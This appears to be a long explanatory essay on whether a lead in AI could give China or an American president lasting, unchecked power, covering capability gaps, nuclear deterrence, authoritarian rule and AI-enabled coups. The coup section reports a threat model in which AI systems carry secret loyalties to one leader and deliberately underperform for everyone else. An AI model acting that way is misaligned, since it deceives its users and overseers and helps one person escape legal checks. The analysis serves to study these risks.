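There is much less evidence that the leader's advantage grows over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If AI had begun to speed up its own development, the line should bend upwards, and so far it hasn't. AI could still be helping researchers just enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

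The evidence on military power is mostly about hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Unlike a real army's network, the simulated one had no active defenders. No country has shown that AI can do decades of weapons research in a few years, and nobody can find out whether the resulting weapons would defeat a nuclear power without using them against one.

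### How far behind the United States is China?

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, by how long ago the best American models scored what the best Chinese models score now. Epoch AI found that every model to top its general capability index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months in late 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine.

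Small gaps in benchmark scores don't show how many months China is behind the United States in AI. When good models answer most questions correctly, one that is half a year behind can score almost as well. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap "has effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 per cent in March. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

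Researchers compare the hacking ability of closed models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which most leading Chinese developers release. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculated for Epoch AI that a later Chinese model was six to seven months behind.

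The British institute warned that its figure could not show whether open-weight models would match the large gains that American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, did not match them, completing 17 steps of the simulated attack against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, it never became able to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

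China is furthest behind in chips. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses an earlier figure of ten times and estimates that this amounts to a lead of one to two years. The gap in models is only about half a year, so Chinese developers are making up part of the difference. According to Epoch AI, a lab with few chips can do this by improving its algorithms and data faster than labs with more chips, copying their innovations, or using their models. Using their models includes distillation, which Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs and training another on them. Copying and distillation can bring a lab close to the leader, but they would not by themselves put China in front, because they depend on another lab being ahead.

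China's strength is industry. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an analysis for the Asia Society, reports that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that spare electricity can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Chinese researchers aren't returning in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

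China could try to overtake the United States by pooling its chips in a single project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that what matters is how much computing power a single project has. When it appeared, Google and China each had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing power, a fifth of the American share, so a Chinese national project could in principle have matched Google. With an American lead of 16 to one, it could not, because Google would have about three times as much computing power as the whole of China if it still had a fifth of the American total.

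Aschenbrenner warns that China could speed up its AI development by stealing a finished American model and using it to start its own round of rapid improvement. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping Chinese labs from evading export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic sells such models, so it would gain from this policy.

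These figures make a Chinese lead unlikely in the next few years. They also weaken Aschenbrenner's grounds for fearing Chinese world rule. If a lead of a few months is decisive, the United States is the country now in a position to use it. If it isn't, China would gain little by moving a few months ahead. But a six-month lag would not help Chinese citizens, because a slightly outdated superintelligence would still be far stronger than anything they had.

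### Would nuclear weapons deter a superintelligence?

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them against any invader, however good the invader's drones are. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect a launch. Aschenbrenner is more confident that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. He imagines better sensors that locate even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

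Neither is backed by a demonstration, and the attacker would need near-perfect success. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and a surprise attack destroys each with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one missile survives. For a 90 per cent chance that none survives, the failure rate would have to be about one in 2,850. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its cities.

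The calculation is less reassuring if one attack can disable every missile at once, for example by corrupting the orders that tell crews to fire. The operators and their communications are therefore a more serious weakness than the satellites, because a country that lost its warning satellites could still retaliate from its submarines after an attack. It might also treat the loss as the start of a war. Amodei concludes only that deterrence might fail and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make a successful first strike likely.

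He also raises the possibility that a country could get around deterrence by taking over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that there was never a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. Nuclear threats have done little to prevent spying, bribery or election interference. But this kind of takeover would require AI to change the loyalties of whole populations, and there is little evidence that it can. It would also have to work on foreigners whose governments were looking for it.

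### Would defences keep pace?

Amodei argues that citizens could defend themselves only with AI as strong as the attacker's. His argument also applies to countries, but it is less convincing for them because the United States would probably have its own superintelligence, and other countries could rent or download models a few months behind the best.

The British institute says the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare, because those with access to the best models can fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar tools. An attacker half a year behind would often find the easiest weaknesses already fixed.

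Whether defence keeps pace therefore depends on whether the leader pulls away. If China pulled away, defenders would lose the time they need to prepare, and Amodei would be right.

### The case against a decisive lead

Sceptics doubt that a lead in AI can last long enough to matter. Graylin argues that AI development has no end point and that models are quickly becoming cheap and alike. He says Chinese models released around the lunar new year of 2026 were within a few per cent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price. He puts the gap at two to three months, less than Epoch AI or the British institute found.

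Prices partly support him. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI had seven models build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $4.08 with a model from Alibaba, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, although a budget model from OpenAI did it for $4.35. The founder of one American start-up cut his monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching mostly to a Chinese model, but said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

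An online shop is also a poor basis for conclusions about war, because models that are almost interchangeable for everyday work can still differ greatly on the hardest tasks, as the hacking tests show. A government would pay 49 dollars instead of four, or 49 million instead of four million, for a model that could break into an enemy's command system.

Graylin's second argument is that advantage comes from using AI widely rather than inventing the best model. He cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model, partly because approving a model for secret work can take over a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, Beijing reasons similarly and accepts being a year or two behind if its weaker AI is already running robots, drones and missile targeting while America's is still in data centres. But this plan makes sense only if superintelligence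 doesn't arrive soon. The plan could also give China military superiority without the best models, so Graylin's argument is more reassuring about the risk of American domination than of Chinese domination.

The other objection is that rivals would respond before a lead became decisive. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Wang concludes that the advantage would have to be decisive immediately. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the piece, adds that it mattered greatly who got the bomb first during the Second World War, but it is less clear that it mattered who came second or third during the Cold War.

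The comparison is imperfect because the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and no practical way to stop Soviet physicists from working. A superintelligence might be able to sabotage rival laboratories and data centres, so its owner could perhaps prevent anyone from catching up. That prospect would give rivals a reason to act early. In a forum post on the American case for racing, Mateusz warns that China might attack first if it expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage soon. American leaders would have the same reason to attack if China were about to gain one.

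Mateusz also doubts that overwhelming strength is enough for control. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. These examples are a stronger argument against an American project than a Chinese one. Governments could easily overrun North Sentinel but choose not to, and the Vietnam and Iraq wars became unpopular at home partly because soldiers died in them. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm. A regime with robot soldiers and few scruples could tolerate much more harm.

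### A world of closed blocs

Amodei also warns of several powers that cannot conquer one another but each repress their own people, and none of these objections applies to that outcome. It requires only that China eventually has a system strong enough to control its own population, not a runaway lead or a successful first strike.

Nuclear weapons would make such a world more stable, because they would stop America from removing the party as well as stopping the party from conquering America. Foreign governments could still send information to Chinese citizens and use AI to weaken the regime from inside, as Amodei thinks democracies should. West German television had such an effect in East Germany, but the censors there couldn't examine every conversation, as a superintelligence might.

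This world would be worse if more of the blocs were closed. If the United States and Europe stayed free, the party would face the comparisons that have embarrassed other dictatorships, and its people might have somewhere to escape to. Closing every bloc would remove both the comparisons and the chance of escape.

Countries without strong AI would have to get it from a country that leads in AI. Graylin says Chinese open-weight models are becoming the usual basis for national AI projects in the 150 countries that have joined China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Beijing can't change or withdraw a model that another government has downloaded, so this gives it influence but not control. Local rulers would decide whom the system watched, unless its Chinese developers had given it a hidden loyalty that they failed to find.

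### What does Beijing want abroad?

At the 2022 party congress, Xi said that China would never seek hegemony or expansion. He also refused to renounce the use of force against Taiwan. The official aim for the world is a "community with a shared future for mankind", which is vague enough to suit many policies. Mateusz finds no clear statement that the party wants a decisive advantage from superintelligence, and says that AI is one of its many priorities. Astral Codex Ten makes the stronger claim that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence.

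China's conduct abroad is mixed. It has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and in 2016 rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims there. Hong Kong's 2020 security law is written to apply even to foreigners who act abroad, and the city's police have offered rewards for help in arresting activists who live overseas.

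Scholars disagree about China's aims abroad. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) uses party texts to argue that China has a long-standing strategy to displace American power, first in Asia and then worldwide. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, examines some 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concludes that China's aims are limited and mostly concern its borders, sovereignty and trade. Jessica Chen Weiss's *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) takes a position in between, arguing that Beijing wants a world in which its own system is safe but is not trying to make other countries copy it.

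Weiss's reading fits the evidence best because it explains both the pursuit of critics abroad and the willingness to trade with any kind of government. But all of this evidence comes from a country whose rivals were at least as strong as itself. A government's restraint when conquest would be ruinous is weak evidence of what it would do if it could conquer others with little loss. Aschenbrenner replies to hopes of Chinese restraint that dictators' records are not encouraging.

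A party with an obedient superintelligence would have less reason to fear dissidents in London or Taipei and much more reason to fear another country's superintelligence, which might be the only thing left that could overthrow it. Even leaders who cared only about staying in power at home might therefore try to control what every other government could build.

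## What would life under permanent one-party rule be like?

People's lives would depend on what the party's leaders wanted once nobody could threaten them, whether the party ruled only China or much of the world. Predictions range from a rich country without elections to endless torture.

### The hopeful case

The most hopeful account comes from a forum essayist who tentatively expects average welfare under the party to be fairly high. The essayist judges a future mainly by how well people's lives go, giving no separate weight to democracy or diversity, but still wants the United States to lead in AI.

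Part of the argument is that governments police opinions because opinions can grow into revolts. If everyone knew that a revolt could not succeed, the party would have less to fear from critics. Tiny drones could disable anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to look for dangerous opinions in advance. People still could not remove the government, but they might be able to criticize it more freely than they can now.

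Market prices reflect what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs. Planned economies have done badly partly because no ministry could gather that information, but a superintelligence perhaps could. The essayist thinks it would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to rapidly industrialise the countryside, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions.

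A second forum writer adds that a ruler with nobody to fear gains little by hurting people. With superhuman advice on how to help them, he would need only a little kindness to do a lot of good. China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, or roughly $14,000 per person. If AI made it ten times larger, the party could keep nine-tenths of the output and still give every citizen $14,000 a year.

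An honest AI could have exposed the false harvest reports that led the Chinese state to take too much grain during the Great Leap Forward, but better information might not have been enough to prevent the famine. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao that the campaign was going wrong, and Mao dismissed him and pressed on. It is also unclear whether planning would beat markets even with good information, because AI would make the economy more complicated as well as making the planner more capable.

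A bigger weakness is that nothing would oblige the party to share what the machines produced. It now needs healthy, educated workers, so it has selfish reasons to invest in them. If machines did all the work, it would lose those reasons, and citizens would live on whatever it chose to give them.

The essayist is far from confident too. Entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed, and free speech may add little to people's lives if nothing they say can change anything. The essayist also expects a closed society to miss out on moral progress, which is a separate question from how comfortable life there would be.

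### Do secure rulers relax?

Some rulers loosened their control after defeating their opponents, and others tightened it.

| Ruler | Why he looked secure | What he did next |
|---|---|---|
| János Kádár, Hungary | Soviet troops had crushed the 1956 uprising and stayed | Freed most political prisoners in 1963 and allowed more travel and consumer goods |
| Francisco Franco, Spain | He had won the civil war in 1939 | Eased press censorship in 1966, but still executed opponents in 1975 |
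| Deng Xiaoping, China | He had outmanoeuvred Mao's chosen successor | Allowed much more freedom in daily life, but sent the army against protesters in 1989 |
| Joseph Stalin, Soviet Union | A party congress had celebrated his victory in 1934 | Had about 680,000 people executed in 1937–38 |
| Xi Jinping, China | He faced no organised opposition and inherited a fast-growing economy | Tightened control of the press, lawyers, universities and religion |
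| Kim Jong Un, North Korea | He had nuclear weapons and had executed his powerful uncle | Increased surveillance and punishments |

Kádár's Hungary is the closest parallel to the scenario, because the Soviet army, which Hungarians could not defeat, protected him, as AI police would protect the party. But Moscow wanted Hungary quiet and could replace him, so he had a reason to keep people content. The owner of a superintelligence would not have that reason.

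China after 2012 suggests that a ruling party can become more repressive even when its power is secure. In 2013 a party document warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and an independent press. In July 2015 police began detaining or questioning about 300 lawyers and activists. No rival party or movement was close to taking power in either year.

The UN human rights office interviewed more than 300 people who had fled North Korea and concluded that people's freedoms there had shrunk further since 2014, according to NDTV's *North Korea Deepens Repression With More Surveillance, Executions*. The state introduced the death penalty for offences such as sharing foreign television dramas. BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV* also reports more forced labour, and wider surveillance aided by new technology. However, some interviewees described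 better treatment of people in detention, according to UN News' *DPR Korea* (2025). People who escape may have had worse experiences than those who stay, and the government rejects the UN's inquiries.

Xi Jinping and North Korea's leaders seem to have felt less safe than they looked. Soon after taking power, Xi reportedly told officials that the Soviet party had collapsed because its members lost their convictions and nobody stood up to defend it. Foreign dramas threaten North Korea's leaders by showing people how others live elsewhere. These cases suggest that a leader would keep worrying long after outsiders thought he was safe. They can't show whether he would relax if no challenger were possible, since no ruler has ever been in that position.

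AI would also make repression cheaper, so even a ruler who gained little from it might not bother to stop. If software can read everyone's messages for about a dollar per person a year, ending the surveillance would save almost nothing.

Rulers can also have motives besides safety. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to defeat rivals, but he also wanted to change how people thought, and a superintelligence would have helped him. A milder regime is plausible under someone like Deng, who gave people much more room in private life as long as they didn't challenge the party. It is less likely under Xi, whose legislature passed a law on patriotic education in 2023.

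### What the party says it offers

The party's leaders argue that order has to come first because a country in turmoil cannot develop, and they call subsistence and development the most basic human rights. They can point to World Bank figures showing that the number of Chinese people in extreme poverty fell by almost 800 million over four decades. In 2021 Xi set a goal of "common prosperity", meaning a smaller gap between rich and poor, by the middle of the century. The party also rejects the charge that China is undemocratic, saying that its "whole-process people's democracy" consults people continuously, while Western voters have a say only on election day.

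Superintelligence would strengthen this case, because the party could promise abundance and expert government without changing course every four years. But the record doesn't show that development required one-party rule. The party's own earlier policies had kept many Chinese people poor, and Taiwan and South Korea went on growing after they became democracies. The party also had to deliver growth to keep its people's support, and it would no longer need that support if it had an obedient superintelligence.

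### Are Chinese people satisfied?

Surveys suggest that most Chinese people are satisfied with their government. According to The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?*, Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and a colleague at Harvard drew on interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found that satisfaction grew over that period. By 2016, more than 90 per cent were satisfied with the central government.

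These answers are hard to interpret, because the authorities restrict political questions and respondents can't be sure who will see what they say. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, some may also treat a survey as a test with right answers, since schools examine students on party ideology. Pollsters also have reason to be cautious. After the 1989 protests, investigators found a report by the pollster Yang Guansan on the desk of Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who had just lost his post. The authorities found Yang guilty of instigating the unrest and jailed him until 1991, American Affairs reports, and he ran another survey that year.

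In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and a colleague found that support for the party exceeded 90 per cent when they asked directly but was only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments, which hide individual answers. In a list experiment, people in one randomly chosen group read a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. Another group reads the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers think true support could be lower still, because some people may hide their views even in a list experiment. In Russia, the same method lowered estimated support for Vladimir Putin by only about seven points.

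Fear may not explain the whole gap. According to *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), people in recent experiments didn't give more politically correct answers when researchers told them the party was involved in the survey. But evidence from Shanghai suggests that people do adjust their answers to the political climate. In 2006, a purge removed the city's party chief around the time of a national survey. Residents then expressed much more support for the authorities, while an indirect measure of their real support fell.

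Not all opponents of the regime want elections, either. Researchers interviewed 62 people in depth, nearly all of them university graduates. Of these, 26 supported only the present system, 14 supported only multi-party democracy, 6 supported both, and 16 supported neither.

Even the lower estimates put support for the party at half the population or more, more than many elected governments have. Its support is probably widespread, though overstated in surveys. But people formed these opinions under a government that still had to worry about losing their support, so the surveys are poor evidence of how content they would be under one that didn't.

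### What would a comfortable version still lack?

Even if the party gave everyone a good income and let them complain, as optimists expect, people would have no way to stop a policy the leadership liked. China's 2022 protests probably helped end the zero-COVID policy, but a party with nothing to fear from protesters could have ignored them.

Minorities would lose the most. The essayist argues that their persecution, though tragic, would matter little to the total value of a very long future, because almost everyone in it would probably be culturally Han Chinese. The party might have forcibly assimilated minorities, or too few of them might have settled space. This reasoning is seriously flawed, because the more completely a regime erased a people, the less that persecution would count against the regime. The essayist accepts that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity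 or human rights for their own sake.

Uyghurs have already lived through mass detention and digital surveillance, and permanent rule would remove their hope that a different government might one day free prisoners and admit what happened. The Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti has been serving a life sentence since 2014. UN experts said in 2023 that about a million children in Tibet were living in state boarding schools that taught mostly in Mandarin. A 2007 rule also requires the government to approve the reincarnation of senior Tibetan lamas, so a permanent regime would claim the right to choose every future Dalai Lama. Political dissidents of any ethnicity would have nobody to appeal to.

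People can also leave China now, and many do. More than 70 per cent of Chinese students who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online report on the dangers of extremist rulers. A permanent regime could close its borders, as East Germany did and North Korea does, and automated guards would make them much harder to cross.

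Finally, nothing would protect people from a cruel later ruler, because neither his colleagues nor his soldiers could stop him. Suppose a new leader took over every 20 years and each had a 5 per cent chance of being as brutal as Stalin. Over a thousand years, the chance of getting at least one such leader would be about 92 per cent. A kind ruler who never died would avoid the risk of a cruel successor, but his subjects would have no remedy if he changed.

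### The worst cases

North Korea shows how bad life could be even without exotic technology. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, while South Koreans are more than 20 times richer. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026) describes hunger worsening in 2025 while the government prioritized weapons. Kim Jong Un still needs soldiers, miners and farmers, but a regime with robots to do that work could let people starve without weakening itself.

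The fanaticism report attributes about 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, and less than 3 per cent to democracies. The researchers are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They list only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as states that fanatics clearly govern today, and leave out China. They call the CCP's approach pragmatic, and guess that only 5 to 25 per cent of its members are true believers. On that view, the main danger is that a future leader will be more like Mao.

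The researchers' worst scenario is a ruler who uses superintelligence to punish his enemies forever. In the past, death has ended every victim's suffering, but technology that kept bodies alive or copied minds running could remove that limit. The researchers first thought the idea far-fetched, so they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey to test whether anyone would want such punishment.

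Respondents counted as consistent supporters of endless punishment only if they met three conditions. They had to agree with a statement such as one saying that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to make evil people suffer forever. They also had to choose "forever" from 11 possible durations of unbearable pain for the worst people, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved pain without end. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans met all three conditions, depending on the wording of the first statement. Agreement with the hell statement ranged from 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and from 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

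The figures come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 people, because the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check, admitted to not answering honestly, gave an impossible age or gave percentages that clearly contradicted each other. The remaining answers were still inconsistent. Between 51 and 57 per cent of people in China and the three Muslim-majority countries agreed with the hell statement alone, but many gave other answers that didn't fit it. One company recruited people in the United States and Britain and another recruited in the other countries, and neither group represented whole populations. One reader argued that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully on the whole, so even the filtered data might be noisier.

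Random clicking can't explain most of the result. Someone answering at random would agree with the hell statement about three times in seven and choose "forever" one time in 11, so only about 4 per cent would qualify. But anyone who always clicked the most extreme option would qualify. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but somewhat milder results.

The difference between China and the United States is less certain. If about 180 of the 1,084 people came from each country, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points.

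Many respondents may have meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil people. But the researchers warn that a superintelligence could make ordering such a punishment as easy as ticking a box in a survey. One leader's wishes would then matter far more than the national average, and a survey of the public can't show what kind of person becomes General Secretary. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what China's rulers would do, but it is a reason not to assume that nobody with absolute power would want such a punishment.

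## Could an American president gain the same kind of power?

An American president commands the world's strongest armed forces, but he shares power with Congress and the courts, the states run their own police and elections, and he has to leave office after two terms. The CCP would need an obedient superintelligence only to keep the power it already has, while a president would first have to take comparable power from people who could see him doing it.

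### Replacing the people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes how an American president might gain such power. Earlier one-party regimes found that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, work slowly or talk to a journalist. These people would become unnecessary if AI surpassed the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots as capable as soldiers.

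Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors. Singular loyalty means AI systems openly obey one leader in jobs where people would have obeyed an institution or the law. Secret loyalty is an allegiance that a system's users and overseers don't know about. Exclusive access means a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else, perhaps because the government has merged the leading AI companies into one classified project.

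Each makes the others easier. A president with the only superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and later whether enough of them would support a coup. If an AI project's AI engineers openly obeyed its head, he could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Secretly loyal systems could also do poor work for everyone except their master, so that only he could use their full abilities.

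A president would need secrecy less than company leaders would, because they have no legal claim to command an army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that having AI systems loyal to one person could alone be enough for a president to seize power. The president could say that soldiers have always obeyed their commander-in-chief and that robots should too. Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access to powerful AI would be enough without loyal systems in the army.

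He also thinks the president would need only part of the army. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup's success depends on what officers expect each other to do. Most officers want to be on the winning side and don't want to fight their colleagues, so plotters seize a radio station and a few important buildings to convince everyone that the rest of the army has already joined them. Davidson reckons that a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing. Instructing military robots to stand still whenever the law is unclear would therefore help whoever acted first, even though the rule sounds safe.

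### The route through the White House

In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on his power one by one. The first steps might all be legal. Governments have many powers they rarely use because they lack staff. The American tax service, for example, audits well under 1 per cent of individual returns. With cheap AI inspectors, a president could have every tax return, permit and grant belonging to his opponents examined and leave his friends alone.

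AI could also replace the officials who might object. After losing the 2020 election, Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin in the state. Raffensperger refused. Senior officials at the Justice Department threatened to resign together if Trump put someone in charge who would help him overturn the result, and he backed down. A president could replace the Justice Department officials with software that obeyed him, but he has no authority to replace Georgia's election officials.

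The government might also depend less on taxing its citizens. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that tax their citizens. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if a government could raise most of its revenue from a few AI companies, because it would lose a reason to keep its people prosperous.

Emergencies would speed all this up. A president who declares one gains more than 100 special powers under existing laws. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Trump did so in 2019, after both houses voted to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall, and the House failed to override him. A confrontation with China would also give a president a reason to deploy military robots before anyone had tested them properly.

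Someone would have to decide what a robot army should do with an illegal order. American officers swear to defend the Constitution but not to obey the president. Enlisted soldiers swear to do both, and military law expects them to refuse a plainly illegal order. Davidson and colleagues worry that engineers might train robots to follow the law and the president without specifying which comes first. Current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. Davidson thinks the Constitution's framers clearly wanted to limit the president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that the text would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president.

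A president with such an army would have reasons not to use much force. Davidson imagines drones that clear a protest without shooting anyone. The president ignores one court ruling and then another, dismisses officials who won't cooperate and jails a few who resist. People might never be able to name the day democracy ended.

### Who could still stop him?

| Who | What they could do | What they would need |
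|---|---|---|
| Courts | Rule his orders unlawful and free his prisoners | Officials who obey the rulings. The marshals who enforce them work for the Justice Department |
| Congress | Refuse money, restrict military robots or remove him | A majority to refuse money, two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and two-thirds of the Senate to remove him |
| States | Run honest elections and refuse to help | Loyal police, and the means to resist if he takes command of their National Guard units |
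| Voters | Elect his opponents | Honest information, and vote-counters who don't work for him |
| Armed forces | Refuse illegal orders | People in enough key posts, or robots that refuse too |

South Korea tested several of these checks at once. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got in, some by climbing the fence, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. The soldiers used little force, and the commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. The lawmakers could vote only because the soldiers held back. Robots loyal to Yoon could have cleared the chamber before the vote.

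Checks on American presidents have had mixed results. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy National Guard troops in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. Congress has never removed a president. It came closest in 1868, when the Senate fell one vote short of convicting Andrew Johnson. In 2021, after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, 57 senators voted to convict him, ten fewer than the Constitution required.

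Congress's control of money gives it strong power over the army, because the Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time and unpaid soldiers eventually go home. Robots that the army already owned would need only electricity and spare parts, so Congress would have to act before the government bought them.

Voters may be less reliable. For *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates. A candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 per cent of his vote share, but only 3.5 per cent when the candidates' parties and policies resembled those in real elections. The smaller loss could decide a close race, but it would do little harm to a president who was popular for other reasons.

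### Are American institutions different in kind?

Many political scientists think American institutions would prevent a dictatorship even under a president who wanted one. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (2025), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way expected Trump to use the state against his opponents so heavily that the country would stop being a full democracy. But they thought independent judges, federalism, a professional army and the difficulty of amending the Constitution would keep him from overturning the constitutional order. They expected elections to still take place in 2028 and thought his party could lose them.

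This is a strong argument about the present. China has no equivalent to any of these restraints, and its voters can't remove a General Secretary. The United States also has newspapers and broadcasters that the government doesn't own, and officials who swear to serve the Constitution, which can't be amended without the agreement of 38 states. AI would weaken these restraints unevenly. It would do little to change the amendment rules, but it could replace the professional army, and the other restraints matter much less once there are no soldiers who could refuse an order.

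Research on other countries is less reassuring. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo found that old-fashioned coups had become rarer and that elected leaders now more often weaken democracy gradually through legal changes. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote. It wrote a new constitution without the opposition and forced many judges out by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004. When the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the court blocked most of what the new majority did.

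In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues counted 59 serious declines in democracies after 1993, and 36 democracies broke down as a result. They found that only about one democracy in five avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. Countries whose courts could restrain the government were more likely to avoid it. Wealth seemed to prevent declines from starting but not to stop them afterwards.

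*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, gives more reason for hope. About half of all moves towards autocracy since 1900 were soon followed by a move back towards democracy, and the share rose to almost three-quarters in the last 30 years. Both findings can be true because a country can lose its democracy and then recover it.

Democratic recoveries matter more than declines in judging whether authoritarian rule could become permanent. An elected autocrat usually still needs officials, soldiers and some public support, and he can lose an election he thought he had rigged well enough. If AI removed those needs, the United States might lose its democracy the way other countries have, without the same chance of recovering it.

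### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Trump administration has already clashed with an AI company over how the government may use its model. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

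The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without its restrictions on these uses. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

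Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. But the government still needed Claude. A month later the military was still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

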